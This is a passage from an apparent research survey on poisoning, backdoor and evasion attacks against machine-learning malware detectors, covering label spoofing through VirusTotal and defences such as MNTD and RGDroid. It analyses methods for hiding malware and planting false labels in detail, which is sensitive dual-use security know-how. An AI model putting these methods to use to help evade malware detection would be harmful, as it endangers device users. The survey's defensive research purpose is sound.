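A support vector machine (SVM), a different type of detector, was harder to attack. In its usual form, an SVM adds up weighted features, so it has no hidden neuron to respond to the combination of trigger and traits. *Jigsaw Puzzle* reports that Leadbolt lay further than Mobisec from the SVM's dividing line between malicious and benign, which fits the attack's much lower success rate for Leadbolt. More poison hid more of each family but also much more of the other malware. A hardened SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so attackers can't rely on a few influential features. According to the paper's supplement,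 the attack on this version needed 5% poison, about 5,000 apps, before the trigger hid most apps in each of the three families. But the hardened SVM's F1 score on ordinary apps was only 0.837.

### Looking for the backdoor with MNTD

The researchers expected a selective backdoor to be harder to find, and tested this mainly with MNTD (meta neural Trojan detection). *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains the procedure. The defender trains thousands of "shadow" models, some clean and some with backdoors, sends them all the same inputs and records their outputs. A second model, the meta-classifier, learns to use these outputs to distinguish the clean models from the backdoored ones. In the version called query tuning, the defender also adjusts the inputs during training to make the two groups easier to distinguish. The defender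 then sends the inputs to the suspect detector and checks whether the meta-classifier's score for its outputs exceeds a threshold.

The results are AUCs (areas under the curve). The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered detector scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MNTD had an AUC of 0.919 against Severi's combined trigger on Windows files. The share of tampered detectors it recognises depends on the threshold, so it can't be read from the AUC.

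For each test, the researchers trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 tampered shadow models, with random triggers drawn from a given set of features. The table shows the results with query tuning, and its ranges cover Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect.

| Backdoor | Features available for MNTD's random triggers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Severi's, Windows | 35 | 0.92 |
| Severi's, Android | 309 | 0.86 |
| Selective, feature space | 10,000 | 0.52–0.55 |
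| Selective, working apps | 10,000 | 0.51–0.52 |
| Selective, working apps | 2,171 | 0.48–0.52 |

MNTD failed against the selective backdoor even when the defender knew exactly which 2,171 features the attacker could add, but selectivity may not be the reason. The selective backdoor changed far less of the training data than Severi's did, with a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.2% instead of 4%. MNTD also had far fewer possible triggers to cover for Severi's backdoor. The Cussul backdoor evaded MNTD too, although it hid most other malware, and MNTD did little better than chance against Tian's backdoor, which isn't selective. A low poisoning rate may be enough to evade MNTD whether or not the backdoor is selective.

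One odd result suggests that the selective backdoor does leave traces. The researchers also ran MNTD, without query tuning, on SVMs with a backdoor for working apps, computed by an attacker with limited data. For Tencentprotect, the AUC was 0.002, with almost no variation between runs, so nearly every tampered detector scored lower than nearly every clean one. Reversing the ranking would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, though a difference other than the backdoor might explain this. But a defender wouldn't know in advance to reverse the ranking, and a reversed test would fail on ordinary backdoors.

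An attacker who controls training can evade MNTD more directly. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), which introduced MNTD, describes an attacker who knows the meta-classifier and its inputs and trains the backdoored model to get a low score. This attacker always escaped detection, and the model lost almost no accuracy. Someone who only submits poisoned apps can't train the model this way.

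### Three other defences

STRIP looks for triggers in the apps given to a detector. It mixes an app's features with those of many clean apps and measures how much the detector's output varies. A strong trigger should keep the output the same in nearly every mixture. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 15% of clean apps, STRIP missed 34% of the apps with an ordinary backdoor's trigger and 88% to 90% of those with a selective one. However, some of the apps with a trigger were harmless, and a selective trigger should have no effect on those.

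STRIP also performs poorly against malware backdoors that aren't selective. In the Windows tests by Xin and colleagues, it missed every file with the trigger when its threshold was set to reject 5% of clean files.

Activation Clustering inspects the training data by splitting each class into two groups according to how strongly the apps activate the neurons in the last hidden layer. One of its tests treats a class as poisoned if the smaller group contains less than 35% of the apps. The appendix to the preprint of *Jigsaw Puzzle* reports that this rule flagged the malware class in every detector, although nobody had poisoned it. It flagged the benign class in two of three clean detectors and two of three poisoned ones, so it gave the defender no useful information. About 100 poisoned apps among 90,000 benign ones are probably too few to affect how the class divides.

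Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that pushes apps from one class into the other, did no better. It found sets of 20, 22 and 28 features that made nearly all malware look benign in poisoned detectors, and sets of 21 in clean ones. The backdoor doesn't make this search easier, because its trigger works on only one family. A defender could search each family separately, but the researchers point out that the attacker could then split their malware into smaller families, each with its own trigger.

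The Neural Cleanse result also raises doubt about how much the attack depends on poisoning. If 21 well-chosen features can fool a clean detector, a trigger of 17 to 47 features might hide some malware without any poisoning. *Jigsaw Puzzle* reports no test of its triggers on an unpoisoned network. The trigger search penalises features that hide malware in general, but it could still choose features that hide the target family from a clean detector.

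### The cost of putting the trigger into an app

To build working apps, the researchers took pieces of code from benign apps, each containing a feature they needed. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Each piece also includes the other functions and classes it refers to, so a program analysis tool can't easily discard it as dead code. But this extra code adds features the attacker didn't choose, called side-effect features. In one example for Mobisec, the attacker wanted 7 features and got 31.

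The next table gives the results for triggers built this way, again with 0.1% poison, from the smallest trigger to the largest.

| Family | Trigger features, with side effects | Own family hidden | Other malware hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 6 | 88.2% | 3.6% |
| Leadbolt | 6 | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Mobisec | 31 | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Anydown | 32 | 69.3% | 28.5% |
| Tencentprotect | 53 | 92.0% | 41.8% |
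| Cussul | 66 | 88.9% | 62.8% |
| Kuguo | 73 | 99.8% | 91.9% |
| Airpush | 80 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Youmi | 98 | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| Adwo | 147 | 97.0% | 90.8% |

The researchers count the first six families as successes. For the last four, the trigger hides the family but also hides nearly all other malware. Larger triggers tend to be less selective, probably because the added code comes from benign apps and makes any app look more harmless.

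Large triggers may also stand out. Benign apps in this dataset have about 50 features on average and at most 182. Adding the Adwo trigger to an average benign app would give it nearly 200 features, unless the app already had some of the trigger's features. When the researchers penalised side effects during the search, the share of other malware hidden by the Adwo trigger fell from 91% to 59%, and the share of Adwo apps hidden fell from 97% to 87%.

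The researchers ran modified malware in Android emulators to check that it still worked. They tested the detector MNTD only on the backdoors for Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect, which had all stayed selective. Testing it on the four unselective backdoors would have been a useful comparison, because they used equally little poisoned data. If MNTD had missed those too, selectivity would not explain why the attack is hard to detect.

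### Old apps, a random split and no graph

All the apps date from January 2015 to October 2016. The researchers split them at random, instead of training on older apps and testing on newer ones, to measure the backdoor without the effects of changing malware. As a result, the detector trained on apps from the same months as the test apps, which a detector in real use can't do.

The researchers partly addressed this by applying the 2015–2016 triggers to malware from 2017 to 2020 that the poisoned detector still caught without a trigger. The triggers hid 48% of the Adwo apps and 66% to 89% of the apps in each of the seven other families with newer apps available. However, the researchers had not retrained the detector. It caught only 212 of the roughly 500 newer Airpush apps even without the trigger, so its developer would probably have replaced or updated it long before then.

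*Jigsaw Puzzle* used one set of search settings for all families in its main tests. The survey *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025) lists this and the focus on Android as limitations, though the supplement does include a small feature-space test on Windows malware. In that test, the attack worked on six of ten families with the default settings, hiding 77% to 100% of each, but it also hid 31% to 73% of other malware. Some independent evidence for Android comes from *PBP*, in which Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the attack for Kuguo and then largely removed the backdoor. Before removal, the backdoor hid 83% of the family at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99.9% at 1%, whereas the original study had reported 97% at 0.1%.

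A selective backdoor may be harder to plant in a GNN. If the readout sums or averages the function vectors and the classifier is a single layer, the app's score is a weighted sum over its functions. A trigger then changes only its own contribution and those of functions within a few calls of it, although adding it can also dilute an average. If the trigger is far from the code that the family's apps share, it shifts the score in much the same way for every family, as in a detector that adds up features. The attacker could make the trigger's effect depend on the family by attaching it close to that shared code, so that aggregation mixes the two. Otherwise, they would need a detector whose classifier has a hidden layer.

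## False labels in shared antivirus scan data

To poison a detector, an attacker has to get files with the desired label into its training data. Outsiders have influenced shared antivirus data before. In 2013 someone uploaded about 300 specially made harmless files to VirusTotal, and Microsoft's antivirus software then raised false alarms for hundreds of thousands of customers. Later, researchers altered 160 harmless Android apps and uploaded them, and antivirus engines flagged every one. In simulations, such false labels weakened some of the malware detectors tested and made nearly all the detectors flag one chosen app. But these labels make harmless apps look malicious, and a backdoor that hides malware has to make malicious apps look harmless. Nobody has yet traced such a file into the training data of a detector in real use.

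### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists an incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples of it within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had turned one file into many variants with a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some variants did not run, but vendors still classified them as the same ransomware.

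According to the last step in MITRE's record, the variants also poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. The record does not identify a model or dataset, and it contains no measurements or references. The number of broken files is unclear, because the summary describes variants that did not always run, while the list of steps describes most of them as failing. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the summary and credits McAfee, so it is not independent confirmation. Nobody has identified the uploader or the motive.

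The variants might have had little effect on a model anyway, because they came from real ransomware and a model trained on them would mostly have learned to recognise more versions of it. Labelling a broken copy as ransomware is an error, but it wouldn't help an attacker much. Many near-copies could give one family too much influence in training, or inflate test scores as the duplicates in MalNet-Tiny did. The incident is good evidence that an outsider can add many files to VirusTotal and have vendors label them because they resemble known malware, but it does little to show that any detector got worse. The record also doesn't mention Android.

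### False alarms at Microsoft

*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) describes an earlier attack that led Microsoft's automated systems to issue three false detections on 7 March 2013, against a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. It then found that, one day earlier, its systems had taken in hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors use to detect malware.

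In their conference slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the same two Microsoft employees, Batchelder and Jia (2013), report that the attacker uploaded about 300 such files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides the sender. Many vendors passed the files on and wrote signatures for them. Microsoft's automated system misclassified them as disguised malware and based a signature on clean code, so the signature also matched legitimate software. A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began in late April. Two crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, an organisation that evaluates antivirus products.

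The attack worked against a system that writes signatures, not a trained classifier, but poisoned training files could spread the same way. An anonymous uploader's files passed through VirusTotal to several companies and a test set. Microsoft responded by changing its automation to recognise clean files made to look malicious. Batchelder and Jia also list a requirement that companies state the source of any samples they share.

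### Engines that copy one another

Requiring several engines to flag an app protects a dataset from one engine's mistake, but this works less well if engines copy each other's verdicts.

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tested for copying by creating 20 harmless files, deliberately flagging ten of them, and uploading all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the same ten files, Kaspersky reported in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. It acknowledged that some companies' own heuristics had probably caused part of this. Its competitor ESET added in WeLiveSecurity's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files.

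Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar experiment. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of all products did, although Dr.Web never had. In the same article, anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of going on to trick rivals into flagging good files. Kaspersky's chief executive denied it.

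These experiments are more than ten years old, and vendors may copy each other less now. But when 15 engines flag an app, some of those verdicts may still be copied, so an attacker who fools one influential engine may get the same wrong verdict from others without further effort.

### How label spoofing works

Engines can also mislabel the same app without copying each other, if they make the same mistake for the same reason. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) exploit this in *Trust Under Siege* with what they call label spoofing, altering a harmless app so that antivirus engines label it malicious. Engines often recognise malware by comparing files with a list of known malicious ones. The attacker adds a tiny file from such a list to the app. The app never runs the file, so it behaves as before, but engines flag the whole app and usually assign it to the added file's malware family.

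The method, AndroVenom, places the file among the app's resources, such as images and screen layouts. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan don't use these, so they compute the same features as before. The training data then contains an ordinary benign app labeled "malicious". The input to a GNN that works on function call graphs would also stay the same, because the added file changes neither the functions nor the calls between them.

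Unlike clean-label poisoning, label spoofing leaves the detector's input unchanged and makes the label wrong. The app does contain a known malicious file, so the engines are arguably right to flag it. But a detector that never reads the file can't learn to recognise it and has to link the label to something else in the app. Lan and colleagues therefore suggest that developers add resource files to their detectors' features.

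### What happened to 160 altered apps

Lan and colleagues tried to take apart and rebuild 20,769 benign apps and succeeded with 20,284. They made a second version of each rebuilt app with one of ten malicious files inside, chose 160 of these altered apps at random and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all 160. On average, 13 of the 62 engines flagged each app, with a standard deviation of two. They also uploaded the 20,284 apps they had rebuilt without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them, so rebuilding did not cause the flags.

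Thirteen engines exceed the thresholds of two and four in the datasets by Hossain and Kamol but fall short of the 15 required in HYDRA's main test. If the counts were roughly normally distributed, about a fifth of the altered apps would have reached 15. An attacker could probably do better by choosing the added file carefully. In each of two trials with a single app, 22 engines flagged the altered version and none flagged the original. The added file in one of these trials was only 55 bytes long. The paper's introduction gives an average of 20 engines, but the test on 160 apps doesn't support that figure.

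The researchers kept the number of altered uploads small because other people build datasets from VirusTotal. They added a comment to each app's page saying the app was synthetic malware made for research, and put a similar note in the certificates they used to sign the apps. Afterwards they asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps, and it agreed.

For a larger test, the researchers ran mobile antivirus products on emulated phones with no internet connection, so that no samples could reach the vendors. Nine of 14 products worked offline. The researchers managed to install 19,067 altered apps, and each was flagged by at least one product. A single flag would not be enough for most labelling rules, but mobile products have fewer signatures than the engines on VirusTotal, and many rely on online lookups.

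### What false labels do to a detector

The researchers simulated the next step, training on falsely labelled apps, instead of waiting for someone to download them. They trained on 80% of the 20,769 benign and 20,329 malicious apps and tested on the rest. They changed the labels of randomly chosen benign training apps to "malicious" and averaged the results over ten random splits.

A detector gives each app a score and flags those above a threshold. False labels train it to give benign apps higher scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid extra false alarms, and more malware then falls below it. The table shows the share of malware caught with the threshold set to flag 1% of benign apps.

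| Features and classifier | No poison | 1% poison | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear classifier | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| MalScan, random forest | 88.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

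The poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, so 1% means 328 apps. About half of the training apps are benign, so at a 20% rate about 40% of the benign apps have the wrong label, which an outsider is unlikely to achieve.

The losses are larger when the developer tolerates fewer false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the neural network caught 54.9% of malware without poison, 43.3% with 1% poison and 14.7% with 5%. The detection rate of MalScan, whose features measure how central sensitive API calls are in the call graph, fell by less than two points at either false positive rate with up to 5% poison. At the stricter rate, its results varied by several points between runs, so any drop there may be due to chance.

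However, MalScan's resistance may come more from its classifier than from the call graph. All three tree-based detectors, including the one that used Drebin features, lost less than 1.5 points at 5% poison and a 1% false positive rate. The linear classifier lost 5.9 points and the neural network lost 12.6. Lan and colleagues report no results for a GNN or for any neural network trained on call-graph features. Since a GNN is a neural network, MalScan's results give little reason to expect it to be equally resistant.

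This attack is probably weaker when the apps are chosen at random. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of how Android malware changes over the years, cites evidence that labelling errors do more damage when they are concentrated among similar apps, even if the errors are few.

### Making a detector flag one chosen app

An attacker who wants to harm a particular app can concentrate false labels on samples that resemble it. Lan and colleagues simulated this with TikTok. They made variants of its feature list that each differed in one feature or probability, labelled them malicious and added them to the training data. The detector should then treat the real TikTok as malware because the app closely resembles the variants.

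Without the variants, no detector flagged TikTok in any run. Five variants, or 0.015% of the training data, were enough to make most detectors flag it at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows the share of ten runs in which each detector did so.

| Features and classifier | 5 variants, 1% false positives | 5 variants, 0.1% | 100 variants, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear classifier | 100% | 0% | 0% |
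| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

At the stricter setting, the two call-graph detectors were the easiest to manipulate into flagging TikTok as malicious, although they had been among the most resistant to randomly chosen false labels. A random forest can probably classify a small group of nearly identical apps as malicious without changing how it classifies other apps. This also makes the attack hard to notice. At a false positive rate of 1%, the variants changed the share of malware caught by less than two percentage points for every detector.

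The test covers only one app, and another app might have more harmless near-copies in the training data to offset the false labels. The researchers also created the variants only in the feature space. For MaMaDroid, they raised a single transition probability by 0.1, although in a real app other probabilities would have to fall. To make a working variant, an attacker would have to rebuild TikTok without the developer's signing key, and many apps check for modifications. These obstacles wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker, because static analysis can read a poisoned training app even if it doesn't run properly.

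### A filter based on nearest neighbours

A falsely labelled app resembles benign apps, so a developer might find it by looking at similar ones. Lan and colleagues tested Deep k-NN, an existing defence that removes training apps whose labels don't fit those of their k nearest neighbours. They used k = 3 and k = 11.

The filter lowered MalScan's detection rate even on unpoisoned data. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 88.6% to 85.1% with k = 3 and to 78.6% with k = 11. At 0.1%, it fell from 66.8% to 18.5% with k = 3 and to 14.3% with k = 11. Malware that resembles benign apps also has neighbours with the other label, so the filter probably discards the examples that a detector most needs to tell similar apps apart.

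The filter did not reliably stop the attacks. With 10% of the training set randomly mislabelled, a false positive rate of 0.1% and k = 11, it raised the neural network's detection rate by about 20 percentage points but lowered the boosted trees' rate by about as much. Against 100 TikTok variants, it made almost no difference at a false positive rate of 1%, and every detector still flagged TikTok in at least 90% of runs. At 0.1% and k = 11, it protected TikTok in both call-graph detectors, but those detectors then caught only 9% and 13% of malware. The neural network flagged TikTok more often with the filter than without it.

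The variants survive the filter because they are one another's nearest neighbours and all have the same false label. This only works if there are enough of them, and the researchers tested the filter only against 100. With five variants, each has at most four poisoned neighbours, so at k = 11 at least seven of its neighbours would be genuine apps. If most of those are benign, the filter would remove the variant. At k = 3, all three neighbours could be poisoned and the variant would stay. The filter might stop an attack that uses few variants, but an attacker could respond by adding more.

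Lan and colleagues instead propose looking for apps with almost identical features and conflicting labels. This seems better suited to the TikTok attack, because a person should be able to easily check five "malicious" apps that differ from a well-known benign one in a single feature.

### From VirusTotal to a training set

Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, but a developer also has to choose it for training. Suppose a developer uses one in 50 of the malicious apps there. An attacker would have to upload about 250 TikTok variants for the developer to select five, which one person could do. To make up 1% of a training set the size of the simulated one, the attacker would need about 16,400 altered apps.

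How developers choose apps for training may limit the attack further. The malicious apps in the simulation came from a dataset with 100 to 114 apps from each of 196 families. An attacker whose added files belonged to ten families could fill at most 1,140 places in such a dataset, or less than 3% of all the apps. Some of the ten family names refer to malicious web scripts, so a developer might exclude them from an Android dataset. If a detector is trained on apps from AndroZoo, uploading the altered app to VirusTotal isn't enough. The app has to get into an app store, and the store's own scanner may recognise the added file.

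Still, VirusTotal's labels are hard to avoid. *AndroTruth* (2025) notes that most widely used Android datasets take their malware family labels from VirusTotal, including the one built for *Better Call Graphs*. *AndroTruth* instead takes its labels from experts' technical reports, which an uploader can't change by adding a file to an app. But experts can't write a report on every app in a collection as large as *MH-1M* (2025), which has 1.34 million apps.

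### Getting malware labelled benign

AndroVenom makes harmless apps look malicious, so it doesn't hide specific malware. It can reduce detection in general, as it did with the neural network, but that helps every malware author equally, and a developer would probably notice the drop. A false "benign" label would be far more useful for planting a backdoor, because it makes a model learn the trigger much faster.

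In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to get malicious Windows programs labelled harmless and harmless ones labelled malicious. Their attack, Bi-Iocane, makes small changes to the parts of a file that antivirus engines check, while leaving most of what a machine-learning detector measures unchanged. Unlike AndroVenom, it doesn't depend on a part of the file that the detector ignores. They used 13 antivirus engines as a stand-in for VirusTotal and obtained false labels for altered versions of 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs. They trained eight detectors on data that included these versions and slight variations of them. On average, the detectors misclassified 92% of the original programs, although the poisoned files for each program made up only 0.06% of the training data. With the most effective of six defences, the detectors still misclassified 82%.

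This attack hides specific programs and has no trigger that would work on others. Its results on the real VirusTotal were weaker for malware than for harmless programs. Yang and colleagues uploaded 30 altered files of each kind. The changes pushed harmless programs past common thresholds for labeling a file as malware, and substantially reduced the number of engines that flagged the malicious ones. But the researchers describe the reduction for malware only as a potential risk. In datasets that label a program benign only if no engine flags it, one remaining detection is enough to keep the altered malware out of the benign class.

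## Evading call-graph detectors without a backdoor

Someone who wants to hide malware may not need to tamper with training, because an evasion attack changes only the finished app. Two studies of such attacks on call-graph detectors report average success rates of 88% and more than 99%. Attackers may still have reason to plant a backdoor, because other researchers got much lower rates when they rebuilt one of the attacks, and several similar attacks broke many of the apps they changed. An attacker using evasion also usually has to start again with each new app.

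### Two attacks and a disappointing replication

*Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents BagAmmo, an attack that inserts function calls into malware. These calls appear in the call graph but never run. The attacker knows only that the detector uses a call graph. They submit altered versions of an app, see whether the detector labels each one malicious or benign, and use the labels to choose further changes.

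The study used over 44,000 apps and 32 detectors. Thirty of the detectors each paired one of five classifiers with features from MaMaDroid or APIGraph, a method that treats API functions with similar purposes as one node. The other two used a graph convolutional network (GCN). For each detector, BagAmmo altered 100 malicious apps that the detector had classified correctly. It succeeded on all 100 apps for all but two detectors and on 99 for each of those two, an average success rate above 99.9%.

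Both GCNs failed on every app, which is the most direct evidence here that evasion works on GNNs. However, each node in their graphs stood for a package or a larger family of functions. MaMaDroid distinguishes only 340 packages and 11 families, so these graphs were probably far smaller than one with a node for each of 27,000 functions. The attack also had to increase the number of calls by 10% for one GCN and 21% for the other. If those percentages refer to calls between individual functions, an app with 58,000 calls would gain about 6,000 or 12,000, far more than a typical backdoor trigger adds.

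*FCGHunter* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can see inside the detector and change the graph in seven ways. The 40 detectors attacked, none of them a GNN, each paired one of eight sets of call-graph features with one of five classifiers. On 120 malicious apps, the success rate averaged 87.9% and ranged from 68% to 100%.

They also rebuilt BagAmmo from its published description, because its code isn't public, and gave it more information about the detectors than the original had. Their two versions averaged only 43% and 41%, compared with 29% for random changes. The next table shows the results for MaMaDroid's family-level features, which both studies used. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an app the label of the most similar training apps, and AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers.

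| Classifier | BagAmmo, original study | BagAmmo, rebuilt | FCGHunter | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99% | 58–80% | 96% | 9% |
| 1 nearest neighbour | 100% | 65–76% | 99% | 12% |
| 3 nearest neighbours | 100% | 53–71% | 93% | 3% |
| Random forest | 100% | 33–40% | 100% | 13% |
| AdaBoost | 100% | 13–33% | 98% | 14% |

Song and colleagues suggest that different apps, graph-extraction tools and models may explain the gap. They may also have rebuilt the attack imperfectly, although they consulted the original researchers about unclear points. Either way, the 99.9% figure is weak evidence about how well BagAmmo would work on another team's detectors.

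FCGHunter sometimes needed very large changes to succeed. Against 13 of the 16 detectors that used random forests or AdaBoost, it more than doubled the size of the call graph on average. Against five of them, it added an average of over ten times as many functions and calls as the app originally had. A few outliers raised these averages, but even a doubled call graph would be easy to notice.

The random changes fooled MalScan detectors with neural networks or nearest-neighbour classifiers 56% to 67% of the time on five of MalScan's six feature sets. Some detectors are evidently so fragile that arbitrary changes often work if the attacker can try enough of them. A backdoor experiment on such a detector could therefore show a high success rate even if the poisoning contributed little.

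### Do the altered apps still work?

Li, Cheng and colleagues ran 50 original apps and their altered versions in an emulator. The two versions of each app looked the same on screen, and the researchers used log messages to confirm that the added calls never ran. Song and colleagues argue that their changes preserve an app's behaviour, but they don't report testing this by running the apps.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, consider even emulator checks too weak, because malware often works without showing anything on screen. They ran original and altered apps on a real phone, used a tool to operate both in the same way, and recorded their calls to security-relevant Android functions. An altered app passed only if it didn't crash, didn't run any of the injected calls and still called every monitored function the original called.

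They applied this test to their own attack, DroidBreaker, and three earlier ones. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack copies code from benign apps into malware. ADE makes smaller changes and also disguises existing code. AdvDroidZero adds components from benign apps and queries the detector to see which ones help. All three earlier attacks can change many kinds of features, not just call graphs.

| Attack | Passed basic build and installation checks | Ran without errors | Same recorded behaviour |
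|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The first row has only four apps because the original code failed to build the other 96. ADE couldn't rebuild any of the new apps, so its row uses altered apps that its developers had released. For the repaired attack, *DroidBreaker* reports 38 successes in its text but 32 in its results table, and many apps failed by either figure.

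Two runs of the same app can differ by chance, so a working app might fail this test. But 46 of DroidBreaker's 50 apps passed, so chance probably explains few of the other attacks' failures. When Scano and colleagues adjusted for broken apps, AdvDroidZero's success rate against Drebin fell from 84% to about 48%.

This criticism may apply less to BagAmmo. Scano and colleagues could not rerun it because they did not have its code, but they expect most of its altered apps to work because it makes only a narrow kind of change. They have more doubts about HRAT, an earlier attack on call-graph detectors, because some of its changes can prevent an app from being rebuilt. FCGHunter takes four of its seven kinds of change from HRAT and combines them to make the other three, so some of FCGHunter's successes may be graphs that no working app could have.

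DroidBreaker also shows that evasion is possible without breaking the app. It got all 100 malicious apps past MaMaDroid within ten queries each, or an estimated 92% after adjusting for apps that broke. Scano and colleagues did not test a GNN. On VirusTotal, DroidBreaker reduced the average share of engines that flagged an app from 27% to 13%, while signing the app with a new certificate reduced it only to 22%. At 13%, about nine of 70 engines still flag the app, which is enough for a malware label in the datasets by Hossain and Kamol but too few for HYDRA's main test.

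### What this means for backdoor triggers

Backdoor attacks raise the same doubts, because adding a trigger to malware can also break it. GTA's success rates, for instance, don't measure whether the modified apps still worked. Its main success rate of 94% would fall to about 53% if it broke apps as often as AdvDroidZero did, or to about 87% if it broke them as rarely as DroidBreaker did. GTA's small additions make the higher figure more plausible, though nobody has measured the actual rate.

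*Jigsaw Puzzle* ran its modified apps in emulators, as did Tian and colleagues, but a modified app can run without errors and still behave differently. The repaired Pierazzi attack copies code in much the same way as *Jigsaw Puzzle*, whose copied code brings side-effect features with it. All 50 apps from the repaired attack also ran without errors, but at least 12 of them no longer behaved as before.

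A fixed trigger has one practical advantage over evasion. The attacker can write its code once, test it carefully and use it in many apps, whereas evasion produces different changes for each app. GTA lacks this advantage because it generates a trigger for each graph.

### Detectors designed to resist evasion

*MASKDROID* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained a GNN to cope with missing information by hiding the features of 80% of the functions and making the network reconstruct them from the rest. The network also learns one reference vector for benign apps and one for malware, and gives each app the label of the closer vector. The network uses only the parts of the call graph near sensitive API calls.

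When the attacker knew everything about the detector, 32% of the altered malware evaded MASKDROID, compared with 41.5% for the next-best detector. The next table covers attacks in which the attacker had to train a substitute model on the detector's outputs. MsDroid is another GNN, and RAMDA is a neural network that uses permissions, API calls and similar features. The last column gives the estimated share of all malware that each detector would still catch, assuming the attacker alters only malware the detector caught before.

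| Detector | Malware caught without attack | Attack success rate | Malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaMaDroid | 76.8% | 69.0% | 24% |
| RAMDA | 80.0% | 19.2% | 65% |
| MsDroid | 61.5% | 13.2% | 53% |
| MASKDROID | 87.6% | 19.1% | 71% |

MsDroid has the lowest attack success rate, but it misses so much unaltered malware that MASKDROID still performs better overall. MASKDROID's weakness is false alarms. Only 71% of the apps it flagged were malicious, compared with 92% for MaMaDroid. Among 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, it would catch about 88 of the malicious ones and raise 36 false alarms. When Zheng and colleagues trained it on apps from 2016 to 2019 and tested it on apps from 2020, it caught only 63% of malware, and only 54% of the apps it flagged were malicious.

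Its resistance also depends on how much of the graph the researchers hide during training. In a smaller test on apps from 2020, the attack success rate was 18% when they hid half of the functions and 46% when they hid 80%.

*RGDroid*, by Li, Hu and colleagues, removes some of the calls that an attacker might add. Functions that work together tend to call one another, so RGDroid divides the graph into groups of closely connected functions and removes calls between groups, except calls to API functions. A fake call from the malicious part of an app to a harmless part would often connect two groups, so RGDroid would remove it. RGDroid divides each graph in three different ways, runs a GCN on each version and uses the highest malware score, so an app passes only if it looks benign in all three.

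The researchers allowed up to 500 changes per app. HRAT, the strongest of the four attacks, succeeded on 6.1% of malware against RGDroid and on 50.6% against a similar GCN that used the whole graph. The other three attacks succeeded on at most 2.3% against RGDroid. Dividing the graph lowered the F1 score on ordinary apps only from 96.3 to 96.1.

These tests were run only in the feature space. Li, Hu and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the calls added by one attack connected different groups, so an attacker who knows the defence might do better by adding calls within groups. HRAT's results also vary greatly between studies. Against MaMaDroid, it succeeded on 70.7% of malware in their tests but only 3% to 8% in those by Song and colleagues. RGDroid clearly improved on the ordinary GCN in the same experiment, but 6.1% may not be a reliable estimate of what a different attacker could achieve.

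Neither study tested a backdoor. Both designs make a detector trained on unpoisoned data less sensitive to small changes, whereas a backdoor attacker uses training to make the detector more sensitive to one particular change. The designs might still make some triggers ineffective. RGDroid initially gives functions written by the app's developer a vector of zeros, so adding empty functions should have little effect. But it keeps calls to API functions, and an attacker could build a trigger from those. A trigger far from any sensitive API call would not affect MASKDROID, but one near such a call might.

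### When a backdoor might be worth the trouble

Hiding a single piece of malware usually takes less effort through evasion than through a backdoor. BagAmmo needed an average of 7 to 19 rounds of contact with the detector, and Li, Cheng and colleagues put the total at dozens of queries. DroidBreaker often needed no more than ten queries. A backdoor requires access to the model or its training data, and an attacker who poisons the data also has to wait for the developer to train on it.

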